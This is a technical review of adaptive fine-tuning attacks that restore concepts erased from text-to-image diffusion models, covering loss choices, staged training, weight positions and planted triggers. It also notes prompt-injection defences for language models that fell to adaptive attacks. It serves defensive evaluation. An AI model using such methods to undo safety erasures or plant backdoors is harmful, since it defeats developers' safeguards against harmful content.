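The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would still recognise them but a classifier gets them wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call an attacker adaptive if he "adapts to what the defender has done". Open weights let him do this. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, explain that the developer of a language model settles on a defence before release, whereas the attacker decides how to train after examining the released weights. The developer cannot get around this by training for longer, since the attacker chooses the length of his own run afterwards. The argument does not depend on the model producing text, so it applies equally to diffusion models.

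Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where an adaptive attacker must both change strategy to counter the defence's design and use considerable resources to do so. A very long run of ordinary fine-tuning meets only the resource requirement. Even a short run can be adaptive if the attacker has chosen the right layers. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of training so that nobody could attribute the damage to an attack tailored to one defence.

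### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

The case for adaptive testing rests on the many defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One trained the classifier to assign them to a separate class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the altered images when Carlini and Wagner generated them against the unprotected network. When they ran the same attack against the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They also defeated the other nine defences, though two of the ten still made attacks harder on simple datasets. Attacks that used the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

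Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had such an evaluation, and got round every one. A common failing was that researchers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat old attacks, including adaptive ones, only as a sanity check, because for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

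The attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed were mostly simpler than the ones they replaced. One defence accepted an image only if random noise left its label unchanged and a few steps of optimisation could change it. The original evaluation used a four-term loss to try to satisfy all the conditions at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier confidently mislabelled, then searched along the line between it and the clean image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence detected none of the images. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuning attack doesn't need an elaborate loss to count as adaptive. Plain denoising loss on well-chosen layers may work better than a loss with many conflicting terms.

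The same pattern appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for the majority were originally reported as near zero. Their way of testing carries over to erased diffusion models, but their success rates don't measure how well such a model resists further training, because the attacks changed inputs and left the weights alone.

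### The attacker's problem

Carlini and colleagues put an attacker who tampers with a network's weights outside the scope of adversarial-example defences, because no such defence could hope to stop him. For a model with open weights he is the ordinary case, so the problem has to be stated afresh. Li and colleagues write fine-tuning as a function that takes the released weights, a dataset and a configuration, and returns new weights. Spelling out the configuration gives

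$$\theta_a = \text{Adapt}(\theta_{\text{def}};\,a), \qquad a = (D,\,L,\,S,\,O,\,h,\,N).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{def}}$ is the released model and $a$ is the attack. The attacker chooses the data $D$, the loss $L$, the set $S$ of parameters to train, the optimiser $O$ (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the schedule $h$ of learning rates (how large each change is) and the number of steps $N$. In a multi-stage attack he makes these choices again for each phase, which starts from the weights that the last one produced. He wants to solve

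$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \text{Rev}(\theta_a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(\theta_a)\ge q_{\min}, \qquad \text{cost}(a)\le B.$$

$\text{Rev}$ measures revival, for instance the share of images in which a classifier detects a golf ball. $Q$ is the quality of the model's other images, and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest quality the attacker will accept. If quality is measured by FID, which falls as quality improves, the attacker sets a maximum instead. $B$ is the attack budget, which includes failed attempts. If an attacker tries fifty configurations and keeps the best, all fifty count toward the budget.

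The quality floor is needed because a model that draws golf balls but draws everything else badly is of little use. Some defences aim for this outcome, known as self-destruction. They let harmful fine-tuning proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general ability. Without the floor, an evaluator would count the result these defences intend as a successful attack.

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the attacks that the defender claims the defence can withstand. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must stay within the threat model, which is the set of goals, knowledge and capabilities that the defender assumes the attacker has. If a developer claims only that an erasure will survive harmless personalisation, a relearning attack shows the limits of that claim but doesn't disprove it. If the attacker is a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service, $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the attacks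 that are possible with the fine-tuning options the provider offers.

Nasr and colleagues oppose any artificial limit on the attacker's compute budget $B$, and regard a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors as lacking the kind of security that cryptography offers. But without a limit, every erasure fails. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with pictures of the concept can treat recovering it as a new learning task, which diffusion models are good at. It is more useful to compare $B$ with the compute needed to teach the same concept to a model that never knew it. If undoing an erasure takes that much compute, the erasure has done about all that a change to the weights can do.

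The defender moves first and must choose $\theta_{\text{def}}$ to minimise this maximum. A test with one fixed attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and it can rank defences in the wrong order. In an invented example, golf balls return in 10% of images after a default LoRA run on defence X, but in 70% after an attack fitted to X. For defence Y, the figures are 30% after the default run and 35% after an attack fitted to Y. X does better on the LoRA test, but an attacker who adapts to the defence restores golf balls twice as often against X as against Y.

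### Where DreamBooth and LoRA fit in

DreamBooth is one point in the attacker's space, though it was designed for a different purpose. *DreamBooth* reports that learning a subject takes about five minutes on a single GPU, and it evaluates the results by how closely the images match the subject and the prompt. LoRA by itself fixes only $S$, but it becomes a single point when run as it usually is, with the denoising loss and a script's default settings.

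| | DreamBooth | LoRA as people usually run it | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | learn one new subject | learn a subject or style cheaply | restore an erased concept and keep general quality above a floor |
| Data | 3–5 pictures of the subject, plus generated pictures of its class | the user's own pictures | whatever revives the concept most, with or without pictures of it |
| Loss | denoising loss with a prior-preservation term | denoising loss | any, including one written against the defence |
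| Parameters | all layers | low-rank additions to chosen matrices | any, chosen in light of where the defence acts |
| Stages | one | one | one or more |
| Stopping rule | when the subject looks right, before overfitting | usually a preset number of steps | at the highest revival that respects the floor |
| Knowledge of the defence | none | none | some or all |

Neither recipe directly optimises for reviving the unlearned concept. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The denoising loss on photographs of a dog is not consistent for reviving golf balls, because it can keep falling without the model regaining the ability to generate them. Any revival is therefore a side effect, and changing the loss is one way for an attacker to pursue it directly.

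DreamBooth's prior-preservation term may hinder the attacker, because it trains on pictures that the erased model generated. Suppose the developer has redirected "golf ball" to parachutes, and a user then runs DreamBooth on "a [V] golf ball". The class pictures for "a golf ball" will show parachutes, so the term reinforces the erasure. Prompts with the rare token [V] may then produce golf balls while the plain phrase still produces parachutes. This follows from the formula and has not been measured, but an evaluator can easily check it by testing prompts with and without the token.

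An adaptive attack can use LoRA. Zloczower and colleagues used it for all their attacks on language models, and an attacker who knows which matrices a defence changed can place the low-rank additions there. This run would have the same rank, length and compute requirements as a default one. Li and colleagues adapted their attack slightly by training AdvUnlearn's text encoder, so one of the highest figures for revival under harmless data came from a test that already took some account of the defence.

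### Is a sweep of learning rates adaptive?

Li and colleagues also varied the training settings when attacking their own defence, ResAlign. With six fixed learning rates and one that decreased during training, IP stayed between 0.001 and 0.018 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++, and between 0.043 and 0.069 on DiffusionDB. Changing the optimiser made more difference. On DiffusionDB, IP was 0.012 with SGD, which simply follows the gradient, and 0.069 with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. IP may be low with SGD only because the weights hardly moved.

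These results are a useful stress test because they show that ResAlign does not depend on one lucky setting. But every run used the same denoising loss on the same two datasets, and none was designed around how ResAlign works. (The results use "adaptive" in a different sense, for a schedule that lowers the learning rate.) ResAlign is a simulated-attack defence, which runs practice fine-tuning during unlearning and penalises the revival this causes. The practice runs already included two of the six learning rates and both SGD and Adam. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence with the attack used to train it probably overstates its strength. The sweep does not test Li and colleagues' separate claim that ResAlign holds up under adaptive attacks.

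The line between tuning an attack and adapting it is blurry, because an attacker who tries many settings on the defended model and keeps the one with the most revival is learning something about that defence. Tramèr and colleagues hold that no automated tool is enough on its own, because a person has to find the weak point first. Nasr and colleagues had considerable success with general search methods that used feedback from the defended system, but they too chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and human attackers still did better. On either view, a search can only find weaknesses within its range, so a sweep of learning rates will miss a weakness that lies in the choice of layers or the loss.

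### How much does the attacker know?

Carlini and Wagner separate attackers by their knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained it but lacks its parameters, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has both. Unlike the limited-knowledge attacker, someone who downloads an erased diffusion model has all its parameters but may not know which erasure method the developer used, which concept replaced the erased one, or which images protected the rest of the model.

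Carlini and colleagues later rejected zero-knowledge tests as evidence of robustness. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that checks for instructions hidden in the text a language model reads, and succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. An evaluator who tests an erased model without using the erasure method's published description may similarly underestimate how often attacks can succeed.

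A developer might still hope to keep the erased concept secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender can easily replace it if it leaks, and an attacker cannot extract it from the system. The identity of an erased concept fails the first condition because nobody can recall released weights. It can also fail the second. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that they could identify erased concepts and estimate their number within seconds. They needed the weights from before and after the erasure and a list of words that included the concepts, but they didn't need to know the erasure method.

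Anyone who has the earlier weights has no need to restore the concept, so the finding is less serious for relearning than for privacy, such as when a provider erases particular people and does not want to reveal who they are. If the earlier weights are private, the attacker would have to guess the concept or search for things the model draws unusually badly. That search would also turn up concepts the model had never learned.

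An attacker who cannot find out what was erased can still run DiMRA, which needs no target. But he can't calculate $\text{Rev}$, so he can't tell which configuration works best.

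## What does changing the training loss add to an attack?

Published experiments on diffusion models give little evidence that changing the loss by itself strengthens an attack. Attacks that add to or replace the plain denoising loss have restored erased concepts, but they usually also changed the training images, which weights were trained, or the length of the run. Apart from an adaptive test that ResAlign's developers ran on their own defence, there seems to be no published comparison of a modified loss with the plain one at equal budget. The case for modifying the loss is therefore mostly theoretical.

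### Four changes an evaluator could try

Most modified losses fit one template:

$$L_{\text{mod}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(t)\,\lVert y - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\,\right] + \lambda\,U(\theta) + \mu\,P(\theta).$$

Here $y$ is the target that the network should predict, and $w(t)$ is the weight on each noise level. $U$ is low when the model still draws everything else well, and $P$ is a term designed to counter one particular defence. Setting $y=\epsilon$, $w(t)=1$ and $\lambda=\mu=0$ gives the plain loss.

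| Change | Defence assumption it tests | Extra access | Result that would show it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality term $U$ | relearning the concept must damage the rest of the model | harmless images, which the attacker can generate | the plain loss revives the concept only below the quality floor, the modified loss above it |
| Reference target $y$ | the attacker cannot find out what the original model would predict | a model that still knows the concept, usually the original | more revival than the plain loss on the same images |
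| Weighting $w(t)$ | resistance averaged over noise levels means resistance at each one | none | more revival in equally long runs, with the learning rate tuned for both |
| Property term $P$ | the property the defence protects survives training aimed directly at it | knowledge of the defence, sometimes the original model | more revival on this defence, but no gain on a plainly erased model |

Researchers have tested the reference target on erased diffusion models. The other three rows are proposals, although existing methods contain relatives of them.

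### Keeping the rest of the model intact

Self-destruction defences such as the one in Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, assume that the attacker uses the plain denoising loss. They train the model so that lowering this loss on the erased concept raises it on related harmless images. In gradient terms, the inner product of $g_{\text{con}}$ (for the concept) and $g_{\text{ret}}$ (for the harmless images) becomes negative, say $-k$. An attacker who adds the harmless images to the loss with weight $\lambda$ changes the two losses by roughly

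$$\Delta L_{\text{con}} \approx -h\left(\lVert g_{\text{con}}\rVert^2 - \lambda k\right), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{ret}} \approx -h\left(\lambda\lVert g_{\text{ret}}\rVert^2 - k\right).$$

Both losses fall if $\lambda$ lies between $k/\lVert g_{\text{ret}}\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_{\text{con}}\rVert^2/k$, where $k=-g_{\text{con}}\cdot g_{\text{ret}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a $\lambda$ exists unless the two gradients point in opposite directions. For example, if $g_{\text{con}}=(2,1)$ and $g_{\text{ret}}=(-1,1)$, then $k$ is 1 and any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 5 works.

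This argument only covers one small step. The closer the gradients are to opposite, the less progress each step makes, so self-destruction could still make the attack take many more steps. Also, a model that works well when released is near a minimum of the loss on harmless images, so $g_{\text{ret}}$ starts out small and most of the damage would come later in the run. Only an experiment can show whether a quality term offsets that damage as fast as it occurs.

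DreamBooth's training loss already includes a weak quality term, prior preservation, which protects one class of images. If DreamBooth and plain LoRA training give different results on a self-destructing model, this term may partly explain the difference.

*SDD* (2025) describes a language-model defence, unrelated to the erasure method of the same name, for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's loss. Its argument starts from the attacker's goal of making a harmful answer more likely than the model's original one. The defence pairs harmful instructions with good answers to unrelated questions, so that making those answers less likely should also harm the model's general ability. But an attacker who adds a quality term to the loss has a different goal, which the argument doesn't cover. Zloczower and colleagues want evaluations of self-destruction defences to measure general ability during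 the attack.

### Copying the original model

A reference target replaces the added noise with the prediction of a model that still knows the concept. On the same images, this changes less than one might expect. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average of all the noise that could have led to the noisy image $x_t$, given the caption. The plain loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \bar\epsilon\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2.$$

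The first part doesn't depend on the weights. If the reference model predicts $\bar\epsilon$ accurately, both losses move the weights in the same direction on average, and using the reference only removes variance from the target. Any advantage should therefore be largest in short runs.

An attacker can exaggerate the prompt's contribution to the reference prediction, as classifier-free guidance does, rather than copy the prediction directly. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and to FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model. The original model supplies both the targets and the training pictures. In its experiments, exaggeration restored substantially more than direct copying did. This is a fairly clean comparison of two losses, but it covers only one concept, one erasure method and one random seed, and neither loss is the plain one.

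Exaggeration also makes revival harder to interpret. On one safety concept, the attacked FLUX models triggered a strict detector 1.7 to 3.0 times as often as the unedited FLUX. The excess over the unedited model's rate is not evidence of what the erasure left behind, because the original model did not produce it.

ReFLUX, a rival attack that trains LoRA on real pictures of the concept, is the closest thing to a plain-loss control. Its developers designed it for FLUX, and two of its loss terms made v1.4 unstable, so Tae and colleagues switched them off for that model. The remaining loss is probably close to the plain one. The scores below for artists are the share of 50 images for which a classifier ranked the right painter in its top three. The scores for entities are the share that CLIP confidently matched to the right one of ten concepts.

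| v1.4, concept and erasure method | After erasure | ReFLUX, two terms off | Concept Score Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | 4% | 38% | 36% |
| Van Gogh, EraseAnything | 12% | 70% | 76% |
| Van Gogh, ConceptPrune | 12% | 32% | 34% |
| Picasso, ESD | 6% | 78% | 84% |
| Picasso, EraseAnything | 16% | 84% | 96% |
| Picasso, ConceptPrune | 26% | 34% | 76% |
| Entities, ESD | 1% | 39% | 56% |
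| Entities, EraseAnything | 28% | 43% | 68% |

In the artist rows, two percentage points are a single image, so four of the six comparisons differ by three images or fewer. The gaps are wider for the entities and for Picasso under ConceptPrune, but the loss may not be the cause. ReFLUX trained small additions to the cross-attention layers, while Concept Score Relearning trained the whole U-Net. ConceptPrune removes weights from the feed-forward layers, which only the second attack could repair. (That can't be the full explanation either, since Van Gogh under ConceptPrune shows almost no gap.)

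Twenty volunteers also rated pictures from both attacks, with v1.4 and FLUX combined. They scored the return of the concept almost equally, at 4.52 out of 5 for ReFLUX and 4.62 for Concept Score Relearning. Concept Score Relearning had a larger advantage in how well the picture matched the prompt (4.74 against 3.89) and how well unrelated content survived (4.68 against 3.91).

The choice of images mattered a great deal. When Tae and colleagues kept the loss but replaced the concept images with unrelated ones, revival of the safety concept fell from 33% to 11% on v1.4 and from 38% to 3% on FLUX. Liu and Zhang's comparison of the ESD-attack with DreamBooth doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either, because the two runs also differed in length.

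This attack needs the unerased model, so the reference target is more useful as a measurement tool than as a threat. It shows how readily the erased weights recover when the training signal is as good as possible.

### Noise levels and protected properties

Plain training follows the average of the concept's gradients across noise levels. A defence that makes this average small may have made every gradient small, or it may have left large gradients that cancel each other out. If they cancel, weighting the noise levels differently would undo the cancellation. Yuan and colleagues noted a mismatch in redirected targets at low noise, which gives some reason to expect gradients to differ between levels. An evaluator can check whether they do by recording the gradient at each level before running any attack.

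If the network can fit every noise level equally well, the best parameters are the same under any positive weighting of the loss across noise levels. Reweighting would then change how fast the concept returns but not where training ends up, so any gain in short runs should shrink in longer ones.

To add a property term to the loss, the evaluator has to know what the defence protects. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) raises the denoising loss on the unwanted concept and also pushes the network's internal activations for it towards random noise, on the argument that the output can't carry more information about the concept than the layers that feed it. A matching attack would try to restore those activations directly, using the original model as a guide. If it did no better than plain fine-tuning, either the scrambled activations were not what hindered the attacker or plain fine-tuning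 had already repaired them.

The closest experiment changed the training pictures but not the loss. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied IMMA and CLAMP, which harden v1.4 against fine-tuning on a chosen painter's work. It measured how much less the hardened model resembled the painter than the unhardened model did after fine-tuning, as a percentage. For IMMA and Van Gogh, this gap was 17.6% with ordinary pictures, 14.1% with slight random noise added to them, and 8.4% with equally slight changes calculated from the hardened model. The calculated changes reduced the gap more than random noise did for both defences and all five painters. Knowledge of the defended weights therefore helped beyond the effect of adding noise, so a loss aimed at the defence is worth testing.

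### Which weights to change

The position of an edit can help an attacker undo it, even without training. ConceptPrune sets the weights most closely tied to a concept to zero, so the zeros mark where those weights were. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used these positions and the surviving weights to restore erased objects in Stable Diffusion v1.5 without images or fine-tuning. Average recognition across twelve object classes rose from 8% to 54%, compared with 93% for the original model.

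Zhang, Ding and colleagues report similar results under SalUn, where recognition of churches rose from 24% to 66% and the average from 21% to 68%. They set the weights that SalUn identifies as important to zero and then restored the concept. SalUn itself fine-tunes those weights, so these figures don't describe the models it produces. The experiment shows that knowing where the important weights are can be enough to bring a concept back, but not that someone could find those positions in an ordinary SalUn model.

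The first implication for defenders is to avoid leaving visible gaps. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues filled the gaps with small random values, average recognition under the same attack was 6% at one noise strength and 11% at another. Recognition was higher for some classes, reaching 30% for rackets in the first case and 31% for starfish in the second. Defenders have to choose the values carefully, because very small ones still stand out and large ones damage the model.

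Hiding the positions of the changed weights is still a limited defence. The attack wasn't redesigned to look for them, so the low averages are little evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive attacker. Someone with the original weights could find the changes by comparing the two files. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't need the positions, since the gradients determine which weights to change.

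Evaluators should treat the choice of which weights to train as separate from the choice of loss. Li, Wang and colleagues rescaled the attention weights of hardened models without changing the models' outputs, so that LoRA updates had a larger effect in some matrices and a smaller effect in others. This lowered IMMA's score for the painter Thomas Kinkade from 18.4 to 4.8 with the same loss. Someone who changed both the loss and the trained layers could easily attribute an effect of this size to the loss.

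### Is the plain loss enough?

Fine-tuning with the unmodified training loss is often enough to break models with no special hardening. Abdalla and colleagues found that an ESD model relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 steps, which they call "essentially equivalent" to fine-tuning standard Stable Diffusion. According to Aladawi and colleagues, George and colleagues revived erased content in every method they examined by fine-tuning on arbitrary other concepts. DiMRA also uses only the unmodified loss. In such cases, a more elaborate loss adds little, except perhaps speed or image quality.

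Modified losses may matter mainly against hardened models, but much simpler changes already weaken many of those. Li, Wang and colleagues lowered IMMA's score for Van Gogh from 17.6 to 5.1 by changing only the learning rate. IMMA's protection was modest to begin with, since a score of 17.6 means that the fine-tuned model still reached about 82% of the unhardened model's resemblance to the painter. For MIMA, which protects several painters at once, a similar change to the learning rate lowered the average score from 20.8 to −5.3, meaning the hardened models learned the styles better than the unhardened ones. Preparing IMMA for several prompts didn't protect it against other wordings, and preparing it for the attacker's learning rate didn't restore the protection.

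Some protection survived. CLAMP's score for Kelly McKernan started at 37.2, and none of the reported changes to the pictures, prompts, learning rate or starting weights brought it below 16.9. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't vary the loss, so it is unknown whether a modified loss would remove the remaining protection. A fair test would make as many attempts with the plain loss as with the modified one, including a search over learning rates.

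## What does training in several stages add to an attack?

Staged training has restored erased concepts in diffusion models, but it seems no one has published a test of whether the staging itself helped. A fair test would compare a multi-stage attack with a single-stage run on the same images for the same number of steps. This comparison is worth making because a defence may work only near the released weights.

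### Leaving the protected region

A simulated-attack defence trains the model against fine-tuning runs that start near the released weights, so it prepares the model only for the region those runs reach. An attacker could first train on something harmless until the weights leave that region, and then train the model to restore the unlearned concept.

A toy model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, illustrates this. It doesn't describe any real network. The released model sits at $(0,0)$, and the concept's loss is the lower of two bowls:

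$$L_{\text{con}}(u,v)=\min\left\{\,1+u^2+v^2,\;\;(u-2)^2+(v-1)^2\,\right\}.$$

The defender has put the model at the bottom of the first bowl, where the loss is 1. The concept is fully restored at the bottom of the second, $(2,1)$, where the loss is 0. The bowls meet along the line $2u+v=2$. The attacker also has harmless data, such as pictures of tennis balls, with the loss $(u-1.5)^2+v^2$. With a step size of 0.25, each gradient step moves the weights halfway to the bottom of the bowl they are in.

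| Four training steps | Final weights | Concept's loss |
|---|---|---|
| concept, concept, concept, concept | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| harmless, harmless, harmless, harmless | (1.41, 0) | 1.35 |
| harmless, harmless, concept, concept | (1.78, 0.75) | 0.11 |
| concept, concept, harmless, harmless | (1.13, 0) | 1.77 |
| harmless, concept, harmless, concept | (0.47, 0) | 1.22 |

Training on the concept alone has no effect, because the released weights are already at a local minimum. Two steps of harmless training first move the weights across the boundary into a second basin, and training on the concept then lowers the loss within that basin. If the two kinds of step alternate, each concept step pulls the weights back before they can cross. During the harmless phase of the successful attack, the concept's loss rises from 1.00 to 1.77, so an evaluator who checked the model at that point would conclude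 that the erasure had grown stronger.

This example was designed so that the order of the stages matters. Nobody has shown that a defence surrounds a real diffusion model with a bowl like the first one, and the noise in ordinary training might move the weights out of a shallow bowl without a separate first phase.

For small steps, the effect of order has a general formula. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, compares one step on dataset $A$ followed by one on $B$ with the reverse:

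$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}=h^2\left(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B\right)+O(h^3).$$

Training on A then B and training on B then A both include the same shift in the weights, $-h(g_A+g_B)$, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two datasets and $h$ is the step size. Halving the step size halves this shared shift but cuts the effect of order to a quarter, so in a short run with small steps, the choice of data should matter more than its order.

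In the toy model, with harmless data as $A$ and the concept as $B$, the formula gives a difference of $-0.375$ in $u$. This is correct for one step of each, where starting with the harmless data leaves the weights closer to where they began. But with two steps of each, starting with the harmless data restores the concept. The formula describes only the bowl that the weights start in, so it can't predict the crossing. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) also cautions that the formula is exact only for one small step, and that experiments are needed to show whether it predicts anything about hundreds of noisy ones.

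Sweeney's experiments give a partial answer. For language models fine-tuned on instructions, a predictor based on the formula picked the better of two training orders 98.1% of the time with one step per dataset, and 73.1% with twenty. For a diffusion model adapted to new kinds of images, it was right 91.1% of the time. None of the experiments involved erased concepts, and an evaluator who knows which order is better still doesn't know by how much.

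### Ten concepts, one after another

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) ran the main staged experiment on erased diffusion models in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on ten related concepts in sequence. When the erased concept was golf balls, the list began with golf clubs and golf tees and ended with yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used 50 generated images per concept, 500 in all. They screened out images that showed a golf ball with a classifier, since a picture of a driving range, for example, may easily contain one.

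The stages differ only in their data. The list of stages depends on the erased concept, not the erasure method, so the attack has several stages but isn't adaptive. The paper's supplement describes the order both as increasing similarity to the erased concept and as increasing distance from it. The printed list runs from nearest to farthest, and Aladawi and colleagues used that order when they repeated the experiment.

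George and colleagues generated 100 images of the erased concept and counted it as revived if a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of them and their image-text similarity (CLIP score) was within 0.02 of the original model's. Aladawi and colleagues later reused both tests. The revival point is the smallest number of stages after which the model passes both. A revival point of 0 means the model passed before any fine-tuning, so the erasure had failed. The original model scored 0.98 on the classifier for both concepts below.

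| Method | Golf balls, before → after ten stages | Revival point | Van Gogh, before → after ten stages | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.00 → 0.54 | 4 | 0.08 → 0.44 | 5 |
| SalUn | 0.00 → 0.46 | 3 | 0.15 → 0.70 | 1 |
| EraseDiff | not reported | – | 0.13 → 0.60 | 1 |
| MACE | 0.00 → 0.15 | none | not reported | – |
| UCE | 0.01 → 0.11 | none | 0.31 → 0.53 | 0 |
| Receler | 0.00 → 0.04 | none | 0.00 → 0.13 | none |
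| SPM | 0.29 → 0.53 | 0 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0 |
| CA | 0.63 → 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0 |

The results varied about as much between concepts as between methods. An ESD model could generate dogs again after two stages, but Pikachu took eight. Styles mostly returned quickly where the erasure had worked. Picasso's style and a cartoon style, for example, came back within two stages after both SalUn and EraseDiff.

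The experiment didn't revive erased content in every method, although Aladawi and colleagues summarize it that way. By George and colleagues' own criterion, golf balls, Van Gogh and dogs stayed erased with Receler. But the criterion can miss revival. Recognition of nudity after erasure with Receler rose from 0 to 0.61, yet the supplement records no revival because the CLIP score stayed too low.

The revival points also vary between laboratories. When Aladawi and colleagues repeated the experiment on ESD-u, golf balls returned three stages earlier and Van Gogh's style one stage later. Their UCE edit largely failed to erase golf balls, whereas George and colleagues' edit worked. The choice of substitute concept may explain this difference; George and colleagues used "outdoor activity". A difference of one or two stages between defences, or between a model before and after projected-gradient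 hardening, therefore means little without repeated runs.

### Was it the order?

With each stage, the model has trained for longer, seen more images and moved on to a more distant concept, so the revival point can't show which of these changes caused the revival. The obvious control is to shuffle the same 500 images and train on them in one run of the same length, but the supplement describes no such run. Aladawi and colleagues used one fixed order.

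George and colleagues trained fresh copies of the erased model on each concept separately until the CLIP score reached its threshold. That comparison can show which concepts are most effective at restoring the model's ability to generate golf balls, but not whether training on them in a particular order helps.

The results for styles give some reason to doubt that training in several stages adds to an attack. SalUn and EraseDiff models regained Van Gogh's style after only the first stage. Later stages sometimes reduced revival. For example, recognition of Picasso's style in the EraseDiff model fell from 0.71 after four stages to 0.53 after ten. DiMRA, which has no stages, also restored erased concepts through long training on other images.

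An attacker who has pictures of the concept may have even less use for stages. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a single, short LoRA run on pictures in Van Gogh's style, generated by the original model. After this run, a detector found the style missing from only 1.5% to 18.5% of images from models unlearned with ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, and from none with CeFlune, the paper's own method. With AdvUnlearn, the style was still missing from 72.5% of images, probably because the LoRA run did not change the text encoder that AdvUnlearn had edited. Training that encoder as well would address this more directly than adding stages.

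*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to write neural-network designs from examples arranged by similarity, and controlled for order by repeating the same steps in shuffled order. The shuffled run's best score was as good or better at three of the five steps, but in one epoch it produced no working designs. Order affected the reliability of training more than the best result. This kind of benefit would matter less to an attacker than to a developer, because an attacker can keep the best of many checkpoints and discard the failures.

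*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) tested the effect of order on deletion rather than relearning, removing the same 30 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in five different orders. One method, SISS, removed 74.7% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across orders. The paper's own method removed 90.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The order of updates to a diffusion model can apparently affect the result a lot, although some of this spread may be ordinary variation between runs.

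For relearning, an evaluator would compare nearest-first, farthest-first and shuffled runs with the same images, steps and learning rates, and repeat each with several random seeds. One shuffled run isn't enough because the result can depend on which order is drawn. In the toy model, two harmless steps and two concept steps can come in six orders, and two of the six restore at least part of the concept.

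### When the defender supplies the later stages

Successive updates can also bring content back without an attacker. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model trained on faces forget individual training pictures, one request after another. Some of the forgotten pictures came back, although nobody had trained the model on them again. With the unlearning method EraseDiff, 12% of the pictures that the model had initially forgotten were back after 50 requests and 54% after 300. With SISS, another unlearning method, 2% were back after 50 requests and 8% after 300.

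The EraseDiff model also generated very poor images by then, so its figures may partly reflect general damage. Kim and colleagues kept the order of requests fixed, so they measured the effect of a longer sequence but not the effect of its order. They could partly predict which pictures would return. Right after a deletion, they searched for slight variations of the deleted picture that the model could still denoise well. The more progress this search made, the more likely the picture was to reappear. An evaluator could try the same check on an erased concept before running a long attack, but nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts revival under fine-tuning.

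### A trigger planted before the erasure

The attacker's training stage can also come before erasure. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who expects a concept to be erased and trains the model to link it to a trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters. A well-meaning third party later downloads the model, erases the concept and finds that its ordinary name no longer produces it. The attack succeeds if the trigger still produces the concept.

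The threat model covers several levels of access. The strongest attacker can change all the weights before publishing the model, while the weakest only publishes mismatched pictures and captions, hoping that a developer will include them in training data. Either way, the attacker has to act before knowing which erasure method the defender will choose. With open weights, the order is usually reversed.

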